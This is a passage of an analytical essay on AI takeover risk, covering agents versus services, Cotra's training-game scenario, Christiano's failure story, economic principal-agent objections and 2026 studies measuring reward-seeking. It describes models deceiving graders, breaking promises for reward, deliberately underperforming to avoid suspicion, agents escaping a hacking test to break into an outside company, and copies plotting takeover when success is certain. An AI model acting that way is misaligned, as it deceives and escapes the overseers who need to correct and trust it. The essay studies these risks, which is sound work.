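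For example, suppose two theories of why a battery fails are equally likely, which amounts to one bit of uncertainty, the same as in a coin toss. In one possible experiment, a certain result has a 90 percent chance under the first theory and a 10 percent chance under the second. In another, the chances are 60 and 40 percent. On average, the 90/10 experiment would remove about 0.53 bits of uncertainty and the 60/40 experiment only 0.03, so the AI would be much more likely to propose the 90/10 experiment. The calculation does not depend on which theory is true or what anyone later does with the battery, so the AI needs no stake in the outcome.

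Progress of this kind could be enough to make the AI transformative. Relying on people for the manual work might slow that progress, but laboratories could use robots that act as agents only within a narrow domain, as driverless cars do on the road.

Owners might tell an AI system to make a company profitable. The system chooses the products, bargains with suppliers, hires and fires, and moves money between accounts, and the owners read a report it writes once a year. They may still be able to change its goal. But the job already requires the system to pay people, persuade them and keep secrets from competitors. It would therefore have most of the means to attempt a takeover, though it would lack a reason to.

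In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan calls a future in which AI owns and runs companies "already dystopian", whether or not the AI is aligned, because it would harm human dignity and democratic government. He thinks policy should prevent it, and is impatient with people who accept it as inevitable and hope that alignment will make it safe.

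Many real firms might end up somewhere between the laboratory and the automated company. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee AI oracles that chief executives could defer to on most big decisions. An oracle only answers questions, so formally it is no more an agent than the laboratory's AI. But if the executive always follows its recommendations, her approval is a formality and the two together behave much like a firm run by AI. She can still refuse, which is a valuable safeguard if she would notice when she should.

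### Transformation without broad agents

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the most detailed case that advanced AI need not consist of broad agents. Drexler expects AI to arrive as "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of services, such as translation or aircraft design, which together could do anything people want done. One of these services is developing new services, so AI could speed up its own improvement without any single system rewriting itself. Separate tools would instead automate more and more of the steps in AI research.

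Translation shows how a service can be superhuman without being much of an agent. The best possible translator might need to know psychology, history and chemistry, but its task is still to turn one text into another. Optimising it for quality and efficiency would push it to use all its computing power on translation, because using some to acquire resources or protect itself would make it translate worse. A deployed system also doesn't have to learn for itself. A fleet of driverless cars can collect millions of miles of experience a day for a central team to use in training, so the individual cars don't need to learn as they drive.

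Drexler expects people to want broad agents that plan and act, and notes that anyone with comprehensive AI services could use those services to build one. But he claims that such agents are optional, and that by the time they appear, people could have very capable AI to advise and defend them. Looking back at the report after large language models arrived, Drexler finds that its abstract model fits "quite well", though the technology was nothing like what he had anticipated. One difference is that the same language model can translate a letter, plan a marketing campaign and operate a computer, so whether it is a bounded service depends largely on how somebody deploys it.

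Bengio and colleagues want to build an AI that lacks agency by design. One part of their "Scientist AI" generates theories about the world, and another uses them to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. The system keeps no memory between questions, and each question has one correct probability given the data, so the system cannot choose an answer based on the effects it would have.

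Even an honest predictor can affect what it predicts. A published election forecast may change the result. A predictor rewarded for accuracy over many years might score well by making the world more predictable, which its developers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train the system on fixed data, with no reward for anything that happens after it answers. Users could also ask it to predict what would happen if nobody saw the prediction.

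A more formal version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), proves that under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few possible predictors do this, and training has no tendency to find them because it never rewards a mistake for its consequences.

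The proof covers only the predictor. Bengio and colleagues put any agency that a task requires into separate software, which people can inspect and which the predictor screens for harm. A user who left out the screening could ask the predictor what an agent would do next, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. Repeating this would create an agent, even though the predictor itself is not one. The paper also gives no finished method for one crucial step, turning ordinary text into statements marked as facts or as somebody's claims, though it specifies what that step must achieve. If the design works, it will show that great ability can exist without agency, but it won't prevent people from adding agency.

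In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) rely more on how people divide work with AI than on how the AI is designed. They imagine AI far more advanced than that of 2025 but expect people and organisations to stay in control, and they expect controlling AI to become a growing share of every job. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan illustrates this with software engineering, which he divides into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that somebody understands well enough to take responsibility for. AI is shrinking the coding part, while the other two are arguably growing. He compares the engineer to a crane operator, who decides where the load goes while the crane does the lifting.

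*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, uses chess as a counterexample. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted contests in which a human and a computer played as a team, and he maintained for almost two decades that such teams beat the best computers. By about 2013, however, the human no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor had attributed the machines' advantage in chess to speed, and suggested that in many other areas people already perform about as well as possible, given the role of chance. The reply points to predicting the shapes of proteins, where people had reached about 40 percent accuracy before AI reached about 90, and where people were not limited by speed.

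The reply is persuasive about ability but less persuasive about control, because the human on a human-computer chess team contributes only moves, and someone who can't improve any move can still decide whether to play. Similarly, company owners regularly overrule managers who know the business better than they do. However, owners can usually tell whether the business made money, and people overseeing AI will not always have such a clear result to judge by.

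### Why competition might favour agents anyway

Human approval takes time. Narayanan estimates that writing code was only about a third of software engineers' work to begin with. If so, even infinitely fast AI coders would make the whole job at most one and a half times as fast while people did the rest at their old pace. That limit explains why engineers still have jobs, but a company that also handed the deciding and delivering to AI would escape it and might gain an advantage over companies that kept their engineers.

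*From AGI to ASI* treats the pressure to reduce human oversight as a significant reason to expect more autonomy, despite proposals for AI that is not an agent. Bengio and colleagues, who made one such proposal, agree that competition between companies and between armies favors AI that acts more independently. They think only global coordination could stop this, and hope that a safer way to get most of AI's benefits would make coordination easier.

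Agents may also learn faster. Chai and Railton cite AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by playing against itself and improved as its designers removed human input. AlphaZero acted only on a simulated board, so its success is a reason to let AI act during training, though not necessarily afterwards. But nobody has an accurate simulator of retail, so an AI system might learn to manage shops best by managing real ones.

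Private incentives can favour broad agents even where the economy as a whole would do just as well with services. An investor who cares more about returns than about how they are earned would prefer one system that looks for profit anywhere to many excellent services that act only when instructed.

Drexler accepts the competition argument for what he calls tactical decisions, where speed matters, but not for strategic ones. In a battle or a fast market, a side that waits for a person to decide will lose. Strategic decisions, such as choosing a war's aims or a company's direction, allow more time and have higher stakes, and people can compare several plans prepared by AI. He concludes that people have little incentive to give up these decisions. This seems right, but enough tactical decisions can settle a strategic one. For example, if automated forces have already answered an attack in kind,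 their general has fewer aims left to choose from.

### Where people would keep checking

The pressure to delegate depends on how much it costs to check an agent's work and how much checking saves. If an agent has probability p of making a mistake that would cost a firm D, and a check that would catch it costs c, the check pays for itself when pD is greater than c. With p at 1 percent and a $50 check, it pays for itself when the mistake would cost more than $5,000. If the agent improves until p is 0.01 percent, the threshold rises to $500,000. So even a careful firm will check less as its agents improve, and the mistakes that remain will be in work that nobody checks.

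Delay is often the bigger drawback of human review, and it varies widely. Clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years, so two weeks of review would add less than half a percent. A driverless car that waited for permission to brake would be useless. Competition therefore gives carmakers a very strong reason to let AI act without approval, but gives drug companies hardly any reason to do so, at least for the decision to start a trial.

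Checking also takes people little time where a machine can do it reliably. A program can verify each step of a formal proof, and engineers can test code before they release it. An AI system could then work alone for a long time while people kept firm control over the result. People still have to judge whether the theorem or the test is the one they wanted, but that takes much less time than following all the work.

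A firm counts only its own losses in D, and it cannot lose more than it owns. It will therefore check too little when a mistake could ruin thousands of other people, unless the law makes it check more. Liability helps with damage that the firm could pay for. For anything worse, governments would have to demand the checks in advance or require insurance.

Some laws reserve certain roles for humans. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every company director to be a human being. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What will remain for people to do* suggests that some tasks may stay human because they call for moral judgment, and others because customers prefer a person. Legal requirements like Delaware's preserve a person whom a court can question and a legislature can regulate, but they do not ensure that this person understands what they approve. For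 example, a director who approves 400 AI-written contracts in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each.

### Can many small agents make a large one?

Keeping every AI system narrow might not be enough to avoid creating an agent, since an organised group of agents can itself be an agent, as Chai and Railton note. But Drexler argues that a system of AI services is not equivalent to a single agent, and need not pursue an overall goal even if each part pursues its own. Markets are similar, in that a fish auction has no goal of its own even though everyone taking part does.

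Separate AI services could become one agent if something joined them. A company might use different services for pricing, purchasing, recruitment and lobbying, each of which finishes its task within an afternoon and keeps no memory of it. If someone then added a program that read all the results, compared them with a ten-year profit target and assigned the next tasks, the combined system would pursue that target over ten years by any means the services allowed.

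Drexler acknowledges that systems built from AI services could behave like agents. He expects organisations that use these services to go on seeking money and influence, as they do now, and he leaves the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in such systems for further study. Regulators who inspected the services one at a time would find nothing wrong. They would have to examine the program that coordinates the services and find out who can change its goal. If the owners can, the system is like an ordinary ambitious company whose work is done by very capable AI services.

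### What agents do in practice

AI agents are already in use. In a 2025 survey that Chai and Railton cite, 99 percent of 1,000 developers of business AI said that they were exploring or developing agents, though exploring them may involve little commitment. Their paper, updated in July 2026, describes AI systems that already pilot vehicles, make financial trades and regulate potentially dangerous industrial processes. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has written about 90 percent of its own code. Businesses evidently let some agents work on live systems, since Narayanan mentions agents deleting companies' production data.

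It is less clear how far companies can trust agents to work unsupervised. An agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time might always manage the same 70 percent of tasks, and a firm could then safely leave those tasks to it. Or it might fail at random on any task, and somebody would have to check everything. Narayanan reports that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two cases. The team therefore measured reliability separately, including whether agents are consistent, cope with small changes, know when they have failed, and fail in ways that people can repair. Over roughly two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

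In July 2026 he concluded that an agent could, for now, have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work and running without supervision. A driverless taxi does high-stakes work without supervision, but it can only drive. AI that ran firms would need all three properties. He hopes reliability will keep improving. If it does, this obstacle to delegation will shrink, and so will the need for checks.

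The premise that AI systems will be agents is already partly true. People give AI tasks with many steps, let it choose the means and connect it to things that matter. This does not mean that the systems have lasting goals of their own. Chai and Railton find that people still set most of the end goals, as a passenger does by naming a destination, and that the systems choose only sub-goals and plans. They add that the idea of agency does not require this limit, since humans and other animals revise their end goals as well as their means.

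Longer tasks will not show whether an AI agent would keep pursuing a goal after being told to stop. A firm can make an agent persistent by giving it a memory and standing instructions, and the goal will still be the firm's. If an agent handles a company's purchasing for a year, we learn that the company trusts it with a long task, but not whether it would stop buying when told to. To find out, people have to change or withdraw the agent's goal and see what it does.

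## Whether AI goals would conflict with human control

An agent that always stops when its owners tell it to cannot take control from them, however autonomous or capable it is. An argument that AI will take over therefore needs a reason to expect agents that would not stop when told to. Hardly anyone wants to build such agents, but the fear is that ordinary training will produce them by accident. Companies reward AI systems for results that look good, and a system can produce those results while pursuing goals the company did not intend.

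### From high scores to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, who proposed the growth measure of transformative AI, also made the most explicit attempt to show how such AI could lead to a takeover. Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures* describes a hypothetical company, Magma, that wants a single model, Alex, to automate scientific research. Magma trains Alex with methods that were already common at the time. Alex learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people working at computers. It then practises many different tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores its many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The grader may be a program that checks whether code runs, but often it is a person judging how good the work looks.

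Cotra makes three assumptions. The first is that AI companies race to build the most powerful models they can, and do not pause before the models become able to defeat humanity. The second is that the training method scales, so larger models and harder tasks eventually produce an AI that can do frontier research by itself. The third is that Magma's safety effort is naive. The company works hard to make Alex safe and helpful from day to day, but takes only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. Cotra finds the second assumption plausible. She adopts the other two to find out what would happen without better precautions, not because she believes them.

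An AI that could do research on AI would understand its own position very well. It would have read about how companies train models and seen a lot of feedback from the people grading it. Cotra compares Alex, her hypothetical AI, to a college student who knows exactly how the professor's politics affect grades.

Such a student will sometimes do better by not being candid. Cotra writes that if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have scored higher by hiding any discovery that the Earth goes round the sun. Today's graders presumably make errors too, and they may overrate quick fixes and underrate rare disasters. The policy that earns the most reward is therefore to work out what the graders will like and deliver it, which Cotra calls "playing the training game".

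Suppose graders judge correctly in 99 of 100 tasks and prefer a falsehood in the other. An honest model scores 99, and a model that plays the training game scores 100. Magma can narrow the gap by hiring better graders, setting traps, and punishing the lies it discovers. But honesty can at best match the training game, and only if Alex never finds a case where deceiving the graders would raise its score.

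In the laboratory this does little damage, and people often flatter their employers without taking control from them. The risk grows when Magma puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to work. Research then moves too fast for Magma's staff to follow, so they score the copies on crude signs such as whether profits are rising. Eventually the copies could seize the computers that record their scores, or deceive or coerce the people who assign the scores.

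Whether the copies would gain by attempting a takeover depends on their chance of success. If cooperating earns them 90 percent of the highest possible reward, and a takeover earns all of it when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, an attempt has the higher expected reward only when its chance of success is above 90 percent. (These numbers are also invented.) Cotra expects that chance to keep rising because she assumes nobody stops improving the copies. If Magma catches and punishes an early attempt, Alex would most likely learn to wait until an attempt cannot fail.

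Alex might want something other than reward, just as humans want money and prestige even though evolution selected them for leaving descendants. Cotra doubts that this would prevent conflict, because most aims are easier to pursue when nobody can retrain you or switch you off. She allows that Alex might really want to help people. But a benevolent Alex would also have had to play the training game to keep its score up. Its record would therefore look the same as that of an Alex with quite different aims, so Magma's training could not have favoured the benevolent one.

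### How much the argument proves

Cotra concludes that a takeover is more likely than not if all three assumptions hold. Her claim includes the condition "without specific countermeasures", so it is a warning about one way of building AI rather than a forecast. If the chance of a takeover were 70 percent under the assumptions, and the chance of all three holding were 20 percent, this scenario would add 14 percentage points to the total risk. Cotra says she is not claiming that a takeover is inherently very hard to avoid. She also thought her scenario was less likely than one in which progress is slower and companies divide the work among more specialised models.

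The assumption about naive safety has held up least well. AI companies now search partly trained models for the behaviour she described, and publish some of their findings. This weakens the conclusion but does not refute it, since a company can look for a problem and still fail to fix it.

The argument also has a weak step, from wanting reward to wanting permanent control. Magma trains Alex to maximise its reward up to the end of the current task. A model that cared only about its score for an afternoon's work would gain nothing from controlling next year's scores, and a takeover would usually take longer than an afternoon. Cotra considers several things that Alex might understand by reward, such as the number in Magma's records or the graders' good opinion, and argues that seizing control would eventually serve most of them. But a model could want any of these only until its task ends. A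 takeover would require that Alex's aims outlast its tasks, that its tasks become very long, or that many copies pursue one another's rewards. Each of these could happen, particularly in a company that wants an AI to plan years of research, but the pressure to please graders does not by itself produce them.

Cotra also assumes that Alex's copies could defeat humanity if they tried. Karnofsky argued for this premise in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), without assuming that any of the systems was smarter than a capable human. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI would be enough to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That many copies could earn money, recruit human helpers and set up computers where people could not easily reach them. To succeed, they would also have to keep their plans secret, without any copy informing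 on the others, and for a while they would still depend on human miners and engineers for power and chips. Karnofsky's argument is a good reason not to rely on AI being too weak to defeat humanity, but it gives no reason to think that AI would want to.

### Christiano's two failures

A takeover need not begin with a single model in one company's laboratory. Paul Christiano, whom Cotra names as the main influence on her views, had already described a more scattered process in *What failure looks like* (2019). It tells a two-part story about what might happen if people fail to make AI try to do what they want, and rejects the picture of a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise.

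The first part concerns goals that are easy to measure. An AI can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice because votes can be counted, but it cannot learn in the same way to help him decide whether she would be good for the country. Police forces would likewise use AI to reduce complaints, which is not quite the same as reducing crime, and companies would use it to raise profits. At first people would notice the difference and adjust the targets. As the systems grew more complicated, people would need AI to make these adjustments, and that AI would also be working towards measurable targets. Investors might try to improve the world with their profits, only for their advisers to convince them that they had succeeded, whether or not this was true. People would grow richer for a while, and there might never be a point at which everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

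Garfinkel objects that people have put ever more effort into pursuing a growing number of measurable stand-ins for what they care about since the Industrial Revolution, and life has mostly got better. Christiano's story holds only if people fail this time to notice and correct the gap between the stand-ins and what they care about. They might fail if they could no longer tell a safe city from one where the statistics looked safe. But they could also use AI to check such statistics, and they would have good reason to.

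The second part concerns systems that seek influence. Training searches through a vast number of possible ways of thinking and keeps those that perform well. A system that wanted influence would also perform well, because being useful is an excellent way to gain influence, so good performance doesn't show whether a system seeks it. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while only a narrow range would match what its developers intend. But training changes a model gradually, so the model might acquire roughly the right goals before it was sophisticated enough to fake them. On balance, he thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

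Systems like these would behave well as long as that was their best way of gaining influence. Christiano expects them to stop once people have automated so much that society could not recover if many systems failed together. The trigger would probably be a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would go wrong, and the damage would put others in situations they had never encountered in training, causing them to fail too. Christiano thinks people could also lose control without any visible catastrophe, for example if generals gave an order and their automated forces ignored it.

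The AI systems might not all defect at once. Those with the most influence would have the most to lose from a general collapse, and might police the rest. Similarly, every head of government could in principle launch a coup on the same day, but this is not a common worry. However, such breakdowns can happen without a plan. After China's central government weakened in 1916, one commander after another became a warlord, each responding to what the others were doing.

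Christiano gives the clearest account of why the loss would be permanent. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined people delegating their work to something like 100 billion AI employees. By then they would have no other way to get the work done, and the collective system could stop anyone who tried to dismantle it. The same applies whenever AI ends up doing nearly everything, whatever the systems' goals. But systems that accepted correction would not use their position to refuse it, so the outcome again depends on their goals. Christiano thought the most likely outcome was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

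### What economists know about disloyal agents

People have always had to rely on others who know more than they do and have different goals. In economics, the person who delegates work is the *principal* and the person who does it is the *agent*. A plumber who bills six hours for five hours' work collects an *agency rent*, the extra an agent can earn because the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does.

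The economist Robin Hanson thinks this research counts heavily against Christiano. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he argues that losses to disloyal agents should grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If AI lets people do twice as much, they lose about twice as much to it and still come out well ahead. Economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions, noisy results and easy coordination among agents, but greater intelligence is not one of them. The standard models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents usually turn out modest. Hanson thinks it is far from obvious that a twelve-year-old monarch would do worse by choosing cleverer ministers, and he suspects the child would do better. He says that anyone who thinks AI will be radically different should have to show why.

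Christiano replies that his scenario does not require unusually large rents. Ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer, just as China's growth has made China richer while also making Americans better off. He sees the danger in what the systems might later do with their wealth, including fighting over resources. Principal-agent models cover only the job itself, including how much the agent overcharges, and leave out what the agent later does with the money. On this reading, Hanson and Christiano could both be right, because humans might gain from every contract with AI and still end up with a small and shrinking share of influence.

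A different reply applies better to Cotra's scenario. Nearly all these models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. The economist Daniel Garrett gives an example where this assumption fails. Someone pays an agent to reduce carbon dioxide, expecting it to capture and bury the gas, but overlooks a chemical reaction that would also reduce carbon dioxide and would indirectly kill everyone. The contract then rewards the agent for an action that kills everyone. Garrett suggests that economists have paid little attention to such cases because the conclusion follows so directly, and he warns against taking their silence as evidence that the cases cannot arise.

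The models also seldom include a principal who is less rational than the agent. A long search, which included asking specialists in contract theory, turned up only two papers that did. Hanson is right that economists have not found smarter agents to be more dangerous, but they have barely studied cases where the principal is less rational than the agent.

The models' most important assumption is that somebody enforces the contract. Hanson's example weakens his case here. Edward V of England inherited the throne in 1483 at age twelve, and within three months his uncle and protector, Richard, had replaced him as king. Louis XIV of France succeeded at four and kept his throne through years of rule by others and a civil war. He was no better a judge of ministers than Edward, but the people running his government saw an advantage in defending his claim and had the soldiers to do it.

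Some considerations favour Hanson. An employer can make many copies of an AI system compete for the same job, which should push down the rents they can extract, and can have one system audit another. People would also stop hiring AI systems that they could not hold to their agreements, if they noticed in time. Hanson's objection refutes the idea that intelligent AI systems must ruin their employers, but it is much weaker against a scenario in which those systems also run the courts and the army.

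### Do models work for the grader?

When Cotra wrote, nobody had a good way to test whether a model was playing the training game, because a model that seeks its grader's approval acts the same as one that follows its developers' intent whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

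The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented articles and textbooks. One set implied that graders reward one coding style while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer another, and the other set implied the reverse. They then gave both copies the same programming tasks. A model that ignored the grader would have no reason to use the style the grader supposedly rewards in both cases. The more the two copies' code differed in the direction of the grader's supposed preferences, the more reward-seeking the model.

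They applied this to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at ability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Their preferences changed comparatively little in conflicts between two other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, so the models were not simply becoming more deferential to everybody.

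Coding style is harmless, so another test examined honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then found that it could not finish the task without that tool.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
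| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model's honesty depended on what it believed the grader wanted. It nearly always kept its word when it believed the grader wanted honesty. It sometimes acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was going against what its developers wanted.

Models do not always write down such reasons. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two of the saved copies mentioned graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took the action that suited the grader in 39 to 42 percent. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but the model noticed a stray line of data suggesting that a grader rewarded even numbers, and it answered 4. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model had obtained the correct answers without permission and submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect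 score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

The test seems to measure what it should. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had separately trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat for reward. The trained model's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that the behavior of a second model that had learned to cheat less thoroughly shifted much less.

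The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 probably went through far less of this training than o3 did, so the effect might need a long run to appear. It might also depend on something particular to OpenAI's methods. Since the trend appeared in one company's model but not in this open one, the evidence supports the conclusion that reinforcement learning can make models reward-seeking, but not yet that it generally does.

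### Which traits training spreads

Cotra and Christiano both reason about what training would select for. Researchers have begun to formalise this reasoning using population genetics, treating a model's possible behaviours as a population and the reward as fitness.

In the simplest model of selection, each round of training multiplies the odds of a behaviour by a constant, which is above 1 if the behaviour earns more reward than its rivals. If the constant is 1.1, a behaviour that initially occurs in 1 out of 100 attempts occurs in half of them after about 48 rounds, while one that initially occurs in 1 out of 10,000 takes about 97 rounds. Making an unwanted behaviour a hundred times rarer at the start therefore only doubles the time it takes to spread. A behaviour that never occurs cannot spread, and if the constant is 1, a behaviour stays as common as it was.

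Real training follows this pattern fairly closely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the best forecast of how a behaviour would fare combined two things: how common it was before reinforcement learning began, and how much advantage it had under the reward. The report also gives an equation for the reward itself,

dR/dt = κησ

where R is the average reward, σ is the spread of scores among attempts at the same task, and κη is a constant for the training method. Reward climbs quickly while some attempts are much better than others, and stops when all score alike and there is nothing left to select. With the constant taken from a single run, the equation's predictions for 318 runs had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

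A trait can also spread without being useful itself. Biologists call this hitchhiking, as when a useless gene becomes common because it sits next to a useful one. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reproduced this in a toy simulation of training. A trait that had no effect on reward but tended to accompany good actions became more common, while traits that tended to accompany bad actions declined.

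Varied training gives reward-seeking a particular advantage, because working out what the grader wants can earn reward on every kind of task, while a trick specific to one kind earns reward only there. *Physics of RL* finds, in a toy model, that enough variety in training lets reward-seeking win out however rare it is at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general method for measuring which pressures make a trait more common. It too predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across all tasks. This is awkward for developers, because varied training makes models useful and would have been the obvious first remedy for narrower kinds of cheating.

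These results support Cotra's claim about the training game more than Christiano's claim about influence. Wherever graders make mistakes, a model that exploits those mistakes scores higher than an honest one, so selection should favour it. A model that secretly wants influence scores only as well as one with the intended aims, which explains why training might fail to remove that desire but not why training would make it more common. The desire would have to start out common or spread alongside a trait that training rewards. A drive to gather resources might conceivably spread alongside persistence, if the models that had it also finished more tasks, but the published experiments do not test for that.

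### Wanting reward and wanting power

Reward-seeking makes a model untrustworthy, particularly where nobody can check its work, but the model would not necessarily try to rule people. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a classic reward-seeker seeks a high score on the current task, while models might have related motives with different risks. For instance, a model motivated to preserve its traits through future training would have a reason to consider what happens after the task ends.

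Højmark and colleagues did not try to distinguish these motives. Their definition covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to avoid modification or gain influence later, and either would have broken the promise. The experiment therefore confirms the part of Cotra's argument about behavior in the laboratory, at least for o3, but neither strengthens nor weakens the part about what happens after deployment.

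The most serious incident so far fits the same description. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called it a warning shot. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and found that the agents seemed to have acted mainly to learn how the test was scored. A large number of agents had defied their developers' wishes and harmed an outside company, so a reward-seeker can be dangerous without wanting power. But people regained control afterwards.

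If a model wants only reward, its developers may be able to bargain with it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests giving such a model what it wants as long as nobody catches it behaving dangerously. In the earlier example, copies that earned 90 percent of the possible reward by cooperating needed a 90 percent chance of success before a takeover was worth trying. If they earned 99 percent, they would need a 99 percent chance. This works only for wants that are easy to satisfy, so it would fail with a system that wanted as much influence as possible. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* therefore proposes that, if flawed training will produce some unwanted motive, developers should steer the model towards a harmless kind of reward-seeking and away from a long-term desire for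 power.

Removing the motive altogether is harder. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that punishing the cheating a monitor catches in training can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, much as Cotra expected. Instead, whenever the monitor caught a cheat, they confined what the model learned from it to a separate set of parameters, which they deleted after training. This prevented cheating, including some that the monitor had not detected, while the model still learned the task. They have so far tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

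OpenAI has had some success with rewarding good conduct directly. In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained models on realistic situations that called for truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and *corrigibility* (willingness to accept correction). The models improved on more than 80 percent of over 50 benchmarks. This is encouraging, and it is the kind of specific countermeasure that Cotra's title leaves room for. But a model that had only learned that graders reward corrigibility would improve on many of the same benchmarks.

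A better test would offer a choice between a higher score now and more freedom from correction later. A reward-seeking model should take the higher score, while a power-seeking model should be willing to accept a lower one. Even this test would be hard to run on a model that suspects it is being tested. When Højmark and colleagues offered models an open choice between the grader and the user, some chose the user and said they did so because the graders would reward it.

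## Whether the change would be too fast to correct

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people had time to regain control. Many writers on AI risk fear that later failures will leave no such time because errors will accumulate faster than people can notice and repair them. Evidence that AI is changing quickly supports only part of this claim, which also depends on how quickly people can correct errors.

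### Three speeds

AI's abilities, its spread through the economy (diffusion) and institutions' response to it can each speed up without the others. A laboratory might train a model that designs better engines years before any carmaker uses it. Carmakers might then all adopt it within months, while the safety regulator still assumes that human engineers have checked every design.

If a law takes five years to go from proposal to enforcement, the economy will grow to 1.16 times its original size in that time at 3 percent annual growth, and to 3.7 times at 30 percent. At the faster rate, nearly three quarters of the output that the law covers did not exist when the law was proposed. Five years is realistic, since the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. Legislators had to add those rules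 during negotiations, after ChatGPT appeared.

But growth alone doesn't determine how many errors go unrepaired. Suppose an economy produces 100 serious errors a year and people take two years to repair each one, so about 200 are outstanding at any time. If errors came ten times as often and people repaired them ten times as quickly, about 200 would still be outstanding. But if people could repair at most 150 a year, the backlog would grow by 850 every year. The premise therefore needs evidence about how many errors people can repair, and growth models don't contain that evidence.

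### How growth could become explosive

Davidson's case for explosive growth relies on a feedback loop between ideas, output and AI systems. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out how strong the loop has to be. In their simplest model, output is

Y = AK^β

where A is technology, K is everything that investment can add to, and β measures how strongly output responds to K. Ideas get harder to find as research advances. On the estimate they use, doubling research effort eventually improves technology by only about 25 percent, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.32.

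Today investment can add machines but not people, so β is only about 0.3. Doubling both the machines and the research effort multiplies output by 2^(0.3 + 0.32), or about 1.5. That is too little to fund another doubling of inputs, so growth doesn't accelerate. If AI could do people's jobs, investment could add workers too, and β might be close to 1. If β were 1, the same doubling would multiply output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5, which would fund a larger increase in inputs the next time. Growth accelerates whenever β is above 0.68.

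Even if technology stood still, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow by 30 percent a year by adding AI workers, provided the hardware for each one cost about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu base that figure on 2023 chip prices and a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain does. If the brain does ten times as much as they assumed, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices, although computing keeps getting cheaper.

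They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn against confidence in that figure because it relies on applying economic models far outside the conditions in which they have been tested. Epoch AI, the research group where both worked, later built a more detailed model called GATE. It links spending on computing power to the share of tasks that AI can do, and assumes that investment becomes more expensive the faster firms try to expand.

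Other forecasters expected slower growth. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that output per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year through 2100. But the survey did not prompt them to think about AI or about how growth had sped up over a much longer span of history.

### What economists think would hold it back

The best-known objection is that if an economy needs some task that AI cannot do and nobody can speed up, that task will limit growth and absorb a rising share of spending. The economist William Baumol observed that a string quartet needs as many musicians as it did two centuries ago, however productive factories become. Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed in 2018 that such bottlenecks could keep growth modest even if machines did nearly everything else.

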